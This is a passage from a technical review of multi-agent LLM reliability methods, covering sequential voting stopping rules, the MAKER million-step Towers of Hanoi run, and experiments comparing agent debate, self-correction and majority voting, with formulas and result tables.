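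A small vote budget may make it impossible to guarantee a target error rate. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can abstain when the remaining votes are unlikely to settle the answer. The rule uses a standard bound on the error of N votes among K possible answers, (K − 1)e^(−NΔ²/2), where Δ is the gap in support between the top two answers. With two answers and a 5% error target, sixteen votes satisfy the bound only if the gap is at least 61 percentage points, as in a split of 81 to 19. The paper's tests had sixteen replies per question, which was too few for the guaranteed version of the rule to work.

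Liu and colleagues therefore tested a looser version without the guarantee. On GSM8K, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight samples, but it left 18.8% of the questions unanswered, all of which the fixed vote would have answered. On the harder MATH problems, it was right on 82.5% of the questions it answered and left half of the difficult ones unanswered.

Anytime validity still requires independent votes. Some systems save money by generating one opening section of reasoning and sampling several continuations from it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* points out that these continuations are correlated because they share an opening. Thirty of them may establish the most likely answer given that opening, but a new opening could lead to a different answer.

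### The first answer to lead by k votes

Wald's test between two symmetrical hypotheses means collecting votes until one answer leads by k. The rule's accuracy has a short derivation if we assume that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w votes for the rival, it contains w + k for the right answer, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the rival k ahead, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every sequence that ends rightly has one such mirror image that ends wrongly, so this ratio is also the odds that the final choice is right. As a probability:

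P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The average number of votes follows from the lead. Each vote moves it by 2p − 1 on average, and when voting stops it averages k(2P − 1), so the rule takes k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1) votes on average. For agents that are right 90% of the time:

| Lead required | Final choice right | Average votes | No error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 90% | 1 | practically never |
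| 3 | 99.86% | 3.7 | 25% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 5.0 | 86% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 6.2 | 98% |

The last column matters for long tasks in which every step must be right. An accuracy of 99.86% is excellent on a single question, but at that accuracy a thousand-step task fails three times out of four. About two and a half more votes per step fix this. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a 95% chance of no error takes a lead of five votes for a thousand steps and eight for a million.

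### A million steps without an error

The largest test of this rule used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the stack stands on another peg. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made every move correctly.

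Each agent made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy leaves exactly one correct move at each step. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The agent returned its move and the resulting position, and the position that won the vote went into the next agent's prompt.

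Meyerson and colleagues chose a model and a vote lead by measuring error rates on a sample of steps and then projecting the cost of a run with a 95% chance of success at October 2025 prices.

| Model | Errors per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
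| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1-nano's price per token was a quarter of GPT-4.1-mini's, but Meyerson and colleagues projected that it would cost twelve times as much overall because its frequent errors required many more votes. They chose GPT-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because GPT-4.1-mini's hosting service was more reliable. At GPT-4.1-mini's error rate, the chance of completing the puzzle, according to the formula, is less than 1% with a required lead of two votes and about 99% with a lead of three.

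The system requested at least three replies per step in parallel. After the third round, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost.

Before voting, MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those above roughly 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model overlooked the smallest disk on top of a peg and so found three legal moves, when according to the instructions there should have been one. It then went over the same moves repeatedly until it hit the length limit.

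Discarding overly long or badly formatted replies hardly changed the average error rate, because such replies were rare, but it removed some of the cases in which errors fell on the same step. If every step had been equally hard and the errors independent, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on one or two steps at most. They counted many more such steps when they allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting.

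One step, number 10,241, needed eighteen votes. The right move was to shift disk 2. Some replies read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies agreed on the wrong move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, with disk 13 at either the start or the end of the list. MAKER required an exact match, so the votes for the wrong move split between two candidates. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the model's most common answer. But in an earlier trial that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times. A small calibration set can easily miss a step like number 10,241, and one such step is enough to ruin the run.

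### Tasks that divide less neatly

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system could carry out a very long plan, which they supplied. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes planning and generating ideas as the next step in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

Giving each agent only one move was essential to keeping the cost low. If each agent makes many moves, two replies match only when the whole sequences are the same. For a million-step task with a 1% error rate per step, the paper's formula gives a cost about twice as high with a hundred steps per agent as with one, and about 17,000 times as high with a thousand.

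In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini agents decide how to break up the task of multiplying two large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split each problem in two, and others voted on the proposals and on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones. Multiplication still has exact answers at every stage, so this extends the earlier result only modestly.

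Many business tasks divide naturally into steps whose errors are linked. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides calculating value-added tax into five subtasks: classifying the transaction, finding the jurisdiction, choosing the rate, checking exemptions and deciding whether the buyer must account for the tax. A wrong classification can bias all the later steps. Five agents voting on the rate would then agree on the rate for the wrong kind of transaction, and the vote would pass the mistake on. According to the paper, dividing a task more finely may not improve the result, because each handoff between agents can introduce new errors.

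Open-ended steps also lack answers that a program can compare exactly. When agents draft a paragraph or choose a research direction, several replies may be equally good. If each vote is equally likely to go to either of two equally good answers, reaching a lead of three takes nine votes on average, and the extra votes only decide between two acceptable options. If every reply is different, no answer can build a lead, and voting stops only at a hard cap on the number of votes. Grouping replies by meaning helps, but it risks counting replies with different meanings as the same answer.

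### When the wrong answer is the more likely one

The formula for the lead-by-k rule has the same form whether p is above or below 0.5, so when p is below 0.5, requiring a larger lead makes the final choice more likely to be wrong. If each vote is right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes all go to one rival, the final choice is wrong 60% of the time with one vote, 77% with a lead of three, 88% with a lead of five and 98% with a lead of ten. An anytime-valid certificate does not help, because the wrong answer is the one the model is most likely to give.

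According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as votes from independent samples of one model accumulate, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. A stopping rule can reach that limit with fewer votes but cannot exceed it.

Bahuguna measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 replies per question from two small models. Compared with a single reply, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. For example, if 30% of replies give the right answer and 50% give the same wrong one, a single reply has a 30% chance of being right, but a large vote has almost none. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a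 great deal on a minority of questions. Voting should do harm less often on these questions with stronger models, since both models are small and Llama started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The same study tested a stopping rule based on agreement. The rule collected eight replies, returned the most frequent answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise continued to 64 replies. This cut the number of replies by 37% for Qwen and 29% for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote. None of the 22 settings tested meaningfully improved accuracy. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on questions with low agreement.

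## Having agents criticise one another's answers

Collecting more independent votes cannot help when the agents' most likely answer is wrong. Debate might, because an agent can change its answer after reading a better argument, though it may also give up a correct answer after reading a worse one.

### One round, step by step

In the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, each round had four steps:

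1. The system collects every agent's latest reply, including the reasoning.
2. It writes a new prompt for each agent. The prompt contains the other agents' replies, the agent's own latest reply, an instruction to use these opinions as advice, and the question again.
3. All agents write revised replies at the same time, so no agent sees another's revision until the next round.
4. A program extracts the new answers. The system then starts another round or takes a vote.

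The builder has several choices in the second step. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, put the most confident peer first, and warned the agents that their peers might be wrong.

A correction is a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and a subversion is a change from the right answer to a wrong one. Let a be the share of agents that are right before a round, c the share of wrong agents that correct themselves, and s the share of right agents that switch to a wrong answer. Then

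share right after the round = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

If 80% of agents are right before a round of criticism, 20% of the wrong agents then correct themselves (the correction rate, c), and 10% of the right agents go wrong (the subversion rate, s), the share that is right falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. Accuracy falls even though the correction rate is twice the subversion rate, because right agents outnumber wrong ones four to one. A round leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy, a, equals c / (c + s), which is 67% here. If agents are already 90% accurate, the correction rate has to be nine times the subversion rate to keep accuracy at 90%.

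### Who reads whom

In the most common design, every agent reads every other agent's reply, so each round involves twenty readings with five agents and ninety with ten.

In a sparse design, each agent reads replies from only a few others. If five agents form a ring and each reads its two neighbours, they read ten replies in total per round. Good and bad arguments both take longer to reach everyone.

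In a centralised design, one agent reads the others' replies and writes the combined answer for that round. This requires little reading, but a mistake by the central agent affects the whole group.

In the fourth design, two agents argue opposing sides and a third acts as judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to a 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues. The result depends on how well the judge can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer, with high confidence. Training may make critics more effective. Wynn and colleagues also cite two 2025 projects that trained some agents to write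 answers and others to criticise them, and that outperformed earlier debates between untrained agents on reasoning tests.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested the first three designs on seven benchmarks, using five agents and two, three or five rounds. The benchmarks were arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, the MMLU questions on professional medicine and formal logic, the commonsense tests HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and HH-RLHF, in which the agent picks the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. The table gives average accuracy over all seven.

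| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
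| Plain vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The plain vote had the highest average with both models. Longer debates did worse than short ones, except when Qwen was used with a central agent. Debates with a central agent did worse than a single agent in every case.

With Qwen, the vote's higher average came entirely from a hundred arithmetic questions, on which it scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote led by 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

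Whether debate outperforms voting can depend on the rule for extracting answers. On GSM8K with Qwen, Choi and colleagues told agents to end with a fixed marker containing the answer, and voting scored 94.0% against 88.7% for a two-round debate. With the extraction rule that Du and colleagues had used, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Choi and colleagues warn that some of the gains reported for debate may reflect easier extraction rather than better reasoning.

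Stronger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, and the best debates scored 94.0% and 86.7%. With three GPT-4 agents, a vote and a one-round debate differed by at most one point on each of four benchmarks.

Giving the agents personas did not change the results much either. On GSM8K, a group that included a mathematician, a lawyer and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after a two-round debate. On professional medicine, a group that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% after debate, a difference of five questions out of 272.

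### Why debate may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer and gives it 60% of the time. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each reply it sees with that answer, including its own.

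Suppose five identical agents all start with counts of 3 and 2. On average, three of their five answers are right, so the expected belief after one round is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

In any particular group, the agents' beliefs will usually change. If all five answers happen to be right, every agent's belief rises to 8/10, and if none are, it falls to 3/10. But the rises and falls cancel out on average. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

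The debate can still change the accuracy of the final vote, and in this example it lowers it slightly. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the agents all have the same belief, which may be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Averaged over the possible beliefs, their majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now tend to be right or wrong together.

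The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. This holds for identical agents who all read one another. If an agent with a 60% belief and agents with an 80% belief read one another, the first improves on average and the others get worse. In a ring, beliefs diverge because neighbours have read different answers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In a test on formal logic, however, the results of sparse debates stayed close to what it predicts.

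The measured accuracies only partly fit the model. Individual Qwen agents stayed at about 79% on HellaSwag through all five rounds, but their accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single agent was right 81.4% of the time, but agents in the first round of debate were right only 54.0% of the time. Agents that only counted answers would not have lost that much accuracy, so something about reading the other replies made these agents worse.

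### A theorem with the opposite result

Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. In their model, an agent considers several possible interpretations of a task, only one of which is right. Each reply is evidence about the interpretation behind it. The agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of one interpretation against another by the ratio of the reply's probabilities under the two.

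Suppose an agent considers two interpretations equally likely and reads five replies. Four are equally probable under both interpretations, and the fifth is four times as probable under the right one, perhaps because it contains a step that only makes sense under that interpretation. The odds become 4 to 1, so the agent gives the right interpretation a probability of 80%. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the fifth reply would add one to a count, like any other reply.

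| | Choi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent learns from a reply | Which answer a peer gave | How well the reply fits each interpretation |
| Main condition | The agents it reads have the same average belief as the agent itself | At least one first reply fits the right interpretation better than any other |
| Other assumptions | Each answer adds one to a count | The right interpretation makes right answers and the task itself more probable; no interpretation is ruled out; replies are independent given the interpretation |
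| Result | Expected belief in the right answer does not change | Debate beats the first vote |

The two theorems describe different kinds of agents, so they do not contradict each other. Debate helps if agents can recognise good reasoning, but has no effect on average if they only count answers.

One good reply may not be enough, even for agents that weigh arguments, because it has to outweigh all the misleading ones together. Suppose the other four replies in the example are each twice as probable under the wrong interpretation. The odds in favour of the right interpretation are then 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/4, so its probability falls to 20%. In practice, assuming that the replies are independent makes the problem worse, because an agent that treats four copies of a shared mistake as four separate pieces of evidence will be far too sure of it.

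### Results in both directions

Hu and colleagues tested debate on judging tasks, such as deciding which of two responses follows an instruction better. They used seven copies of one model and up to ten rounds, stopping early if all seven agreed. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one.

| Benchmark | Model | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
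| LLMBar (following instructions) | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| LLMBar | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| BIG-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Most differences were smaller than the reported margins of error, which were usually between two and four points. Still, Gemini-2.0-Flash, the strongest model tested, gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. The smaller models gained in nine of sixteen cases. Stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument, but results from one strong model are little evidence for this. The debates could also require about ten times as many model calls as the vote.

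Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps most on difficult tasks, where the first answers vary, and adds little where agents mostly agree from the start. Early agreement may explain why some gains were small, but not why Llama lost nearly eight points on BIG-Bench, where the agents must have given up right answers.

Agreement reached through debate is also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among agents who answered independently. On JudgeBench, another judging test, the number of agents who were right varied widely before the debate. By the second round, in most groups either all seven agents were right or none were.

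### Are the other agents' answers doing the work?

A debate gives each agent other agents' replies, but it also gives it a second attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the two by comparing three conditions, each with ten copies of a model and three rounds, the first of which was the independent answer:

- **Debate.** Each agent revised its answer after reading the nine others.
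- **Isolated self-correction.** Each agent received the same kind of revision prompt with its own earlier answer but no peer replies.
- **Unrelated text.** Each agent received other agents' reasoning about different problems.

All three ended in a vote. The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger, less common ones, and MMLU-Hard, which contains difficult MMLU questions from subjects such as college physics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 problems on GSM-Hard, and every other combination of model and test used 100. The correction and subversion rates in the table are for the debates.

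| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Correction rate | Subversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 10.7% | 70.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
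| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, and nearly all the extra tokens went to reading peers' replies. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reasoning about unrelated problems was more useful than reasoning about the same problem. The unrelated text may have included arithmetic methods that carried over, so it may not have been pure noise.

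In one case, GSM-Hard, the second attempt itself helped a lot. In the first round, only 39.7% of the problems had a correct answer from any of the ten Qwen agents, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. All three kinds of revision reached about 60%. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of working, which may have been too few. A plain vote is therefore not always the best low-compute option, because asking each agent to look again on its own can help a great deal when first answers are rushed.

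The worst result was Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time. The break-even formula gives 10.7 / (10.7 + 70.0) = 13% for these rates, and the agents ended the debate at 14% accuracy. In 96 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, at least one agent had started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had.

Agents sometimes abandon right answers even without hearing from a peer. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard switched from right to wrong 6.9% of the time in debate and 6.2% of the time when revising alone. A builder therefore has to measure both rates to know how debate affects right answers.

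Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity. After debate, Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard gave the most common peer answer 85.5% of the time. But 87.2% of the agents, on average, had already agreed in the first round, so this figure alone does not show that many changed their answers to fit in. The GSM-Hard results are better evidence, because Qwen agents agreed more with debate (83.5%) than with self-correction (73.0%) but were less accurate.

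Two further tests show how much the effect depends on settings. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points for Ministral on MMLU-Hard. Most of the gap came from replies that were cut off before stating an answer, and it shrank to 3.3 points when the limit was 1,024 tokens. In the other test, raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 cut Qwen's self-correction score on MMLU-Hard from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below the 61.7% for debate. Self-correction's advantage was not stable on this benchmark, which had only 100 questions.

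### Groups of unequal agents

Wynn and colleagues found that debate between weak and strong agents often lowered accuracy, even though a weak agent could learn a lot from a strong one, while identical agents have little to learn from each other. They ran two-round debates among three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each debate with a vote on the same agents' first answers. Debate was less accurate than the vote in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA.

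| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

*Change in accuracy after debate, in percentage points*

On MMLU, debate raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4% in the group with one of each model, so the weaker agents did improve. GPT-4o-mini alone was still far more accurate, and a builder who knew that would do better to use only that model.

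Across the debates, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. This is a serious weakness because these are the cases where debate could improve on a vote.

To reduce the number of right answers lost, Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise that payoff. The number lost did not fall significantly, and in many cases it rose.

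### Keeping answers that match the majority

A majority vote is usually more reliable than a single agent, so the system can use it during a debate to help preserve the majority answer. Choi and colleagues tested two rules for doing this with Qwen. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the second, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer and otherwise generates a new answer.

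After five rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answers, average accuracy was 75.2% with the first rule and 75.8% with the second, compared with about 71% for an ordinary debate. Both rules recovered most of the accuracy that debate had lost, but a plain vote still did better, at 76.9%, and needed no debate. This is unsurprising because the rules work by pulling the debate back towards the vote, which they do just as strongly when the majority is wrong as when it is right.

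A third variant locked each agent's answer once it was right, while wrong answers could still change, and reached 82.9%. Choi and colleagues call it an oracle because it uses the answer key. Deployed systems don't have an answer key, so they can't use this method, but its accuracy serves as an upper bound for methods that try to protect right answers.

The bound is also generous because it counts lucky guesses. An agent that guesses at random between two options has a 98% chance of choosing the right one at least once in six attempts, and the oracle would then keep that answer. A practical method would need some other sign that an answer is right, such as a passed test or a reliable source.

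### Starting with more varied answers

A debate is less likely to reach the right answer if no agent starts with it. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled ten candidate answers and chose five for the debate, including as many different answers as possible. The share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

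Choosing answers for variety removes some of the repeated answers that a vote relies on. If seven of ten candidate answers are A, two are B and one is C, A has 70% of the support and is probably right. A selection of five that includes all three answers can give A at most 60%. The agents then have to make up for the lost support by recognising A's merits.

Debates that started from varied answers beat a plain vote over five answers in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in the other five. The debates had ten sampled answers to start from, so a vote over ten would have been a fairer comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starting answers improve debate, but the proof assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed. Their data support this only weakly. The correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debate was 0.07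 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

### Calibrated confidence

An agent could also give more weight to peers that are more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. In the counting model, agents then add each answer's weight to the count instead of adding one.

Take the earlier agent with counts of 3 and 2, and suppose it reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If right answers carry a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones a weight of 0.5, its belief becomes

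(3 + 3 × 1.5) / (5 + 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 7.5 / 10.5 = 71%

Without the weights, it would have stayed at 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that if more confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round.

Asking agents for a confidence score is not enough to meet that condition. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, 78% to 96% of the scores agents gave with their first answers were 100, the maximum. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.02 to 0.17. On MMLU-Hard, debate made confidence a weaker sign of correctness. After revising alone, Qwen agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong ones, but after debate the difference was only 1.4 points.

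Zhu and colleagues instead trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The agents earned reward for answering correctly after reading other agents' answers, and for stating confidence that matched whether their answer was right. Confident wrong answers received the largest penalty. Training on both parts of the reward taught the agents to state useful confidence scores and to take other agents' scores into account.

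Combining trained confidence with varied starts beat the plain vote in all 16 comparisons, by about 2.5 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.2 points for Llama on HellaSwag to 7.1 points for Qwen on formal logic. They also extended to two benchmarks not used in training. On GPQA, Llama's score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

Part of this gain could come from training alone, since the agents in the plain vote were not trained. Zhu and colleagues checked this with agents trained to find the right answer among their peers' replies, but without the reward for confidence. Agents trained with the reward did better than these in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. The comparison does not include a vote among the trained agents' independent answers, which would show how much the debate itself adds.

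This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but also the hardest to reproduce, because a builder needs questions with known answers and the ability to train the model, which rules out many commercial systems.

### Reading fewer replies

Sparse communication reduces computation more reliably than it raises accuracy. In tests by Choi and colleagues, sparse and fully connected designs had average accuracies within about one point of each other after both two and five rounds, with both models.

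Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many of its nine peers each Qwen agent read.

| Peers read | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard | Tokens per GSM-Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-correction) | 61.0% | 66.7% | 5,396 |
| Two | 59.7% | 60.7% | 8,251 |
| Four | 56.7% | 59.7% | 11,134 |
| Nine | 58.8% | 60.7% | 18,240 |

Agents that read two peers' answers did as well as those that read nine, and used less than half as many tokens. But agents did best when they read none. If a builder has already decided to use debate, having each agent read only a few peers' answers is a sensible default, but there is still reason to compare debate with a vote or with self-correction before choosing it.

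### What may differ with stronger models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's frontier models, and some of the failures probably come from that weakness. If a model loses track of a simple calculation when its prompt gets longer, or runs out of space before answering, its results are weak evidence about models that handle long prompts easily. Stronger models may also be better at judging an argument on its merits, as Gemini-2.0-Flash's consistent gains suggest, and the theorem of Hu and colleagues depends on that ability.

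Other results give less reason to expect debate to help. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B gained almost nothing from debate over a vote, and the scores of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on every test. Harder questions would test debate better, because these models were already right on most questions in several of the benchmarks. Debate therefore had few errors to correct and could have made many right answers wrong.

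Agreement may be even less informative with larger models. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard debate with Qwen2.5-32B, 96.5% of agents agreed at the end, compared with 83.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Better models agree more often partly because they are right more often, so the increase may not be due to conformity. But the studies of correlated errors found that frontier models also share many of their errors, and a peer that has made the same mistake is unlikely to point it out.

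Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open how peer criticism affects models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may already reconsider its answer several times before other agents see it. That could make it harder to talk out of a right answer, but could also leave fewer errors for a second attempt to fix, whether alone or in a debate. Reading long chains of reasoning from several peers would also take much more compute. A builder can measure these effects on answers with a calibration set by recording each agent's answer before and after one round, running the same revision without peer replies, and comparing the correction and subversion rates.

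## Deciding when to stop a discussion

Every extra round of debate adds at least one call per agent and can lower accuracy. Stopping rules for votes assume that agents answer separately, so builders can't reuse them unchanged for debates. A rule for debates needs a signal measurable after each round, a threshold for ending the debate, and a hard cap on the number of rounds.

| Rule | Signal | Typical threshold | Typical hard cap | Typical failure |
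|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | None | None | The chosen number, often two or three | Easy questions cost as much as hard ones |
| Agreement | Share of agents with the same answer | More than half, two thirds or all | Four to ten rounds | The agents share a mistake |
| Score threshold | Latest consensus score | A number such as 0.85 | Eight rounds | The threshold does not suit the judge's usual scores |
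| Stability | Change since the previous round | Little or no change for two or three rounds | Ten rounds | The agents have settled on a mistake |
| Sequential test | All consensus scores so far | A total of 2.94 or −2.94 | Eight rounds | Uninformative scores send every debate to the cap |
| Trained moderator | The question and the latest replies | Learned in training | Five rounds | Questions differ from those used in training |

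### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds chosen by the builder. This makes the number of calls predictable, but the system uses as many calls on a question that every agent answers correctly in the first round as on one they disagree on.

Adding rounds of discussion rarely helps. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents discuss for one to ten rounds before voting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds grew, although it jumped at ten rounds. Each setting was run only three times, so the jump may be chance. When they kept three rounds and varied the number of agents from one to ten, accuracy tended to rise slightly as agents were added. They therefore recommend adding agents instead of rounds.

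The researchers also tried one extra round, in which agents saw the group's final answer and could replace it. This made the answer worse in about 3% of cases on two reasoning tests and changed little on two knowledge tests. The agents could recognise many bad answers, since they objected to 75% of the wrong answers taken from another model. But on StrategyQA, they objected 60% less often when they could also see the discussion behind the group's answer. Agents in an ordinary debate usually see that discussion, which may be one reason late rounds correct so few errors.

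### Agreement among the agents

An agreement rule ends a debate once enough agents accept the same answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested three thresholds: more than 50% of the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. With three agents, the 50% and 66% thresholds, taken literally, both require two agents. The agents spoke in turn and said whether they agreed with the previous message, for up to five rounds. The study also tested four voting rules, in which agents voted after three rounds of discussion. If the vote was tied, they discussed for another round and voted again.

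Agreement rules ended the debate after an average of 1.42 rounds, and voting rules after 3.38. Most of this difference arose because the design did not allow voting before the third round.

| Test | One agent | Agreement rules | Voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, with ten options) | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
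| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (long murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

*Average scores out of 100 with Llama 3 8B. The voting average leaves out approval voting.*

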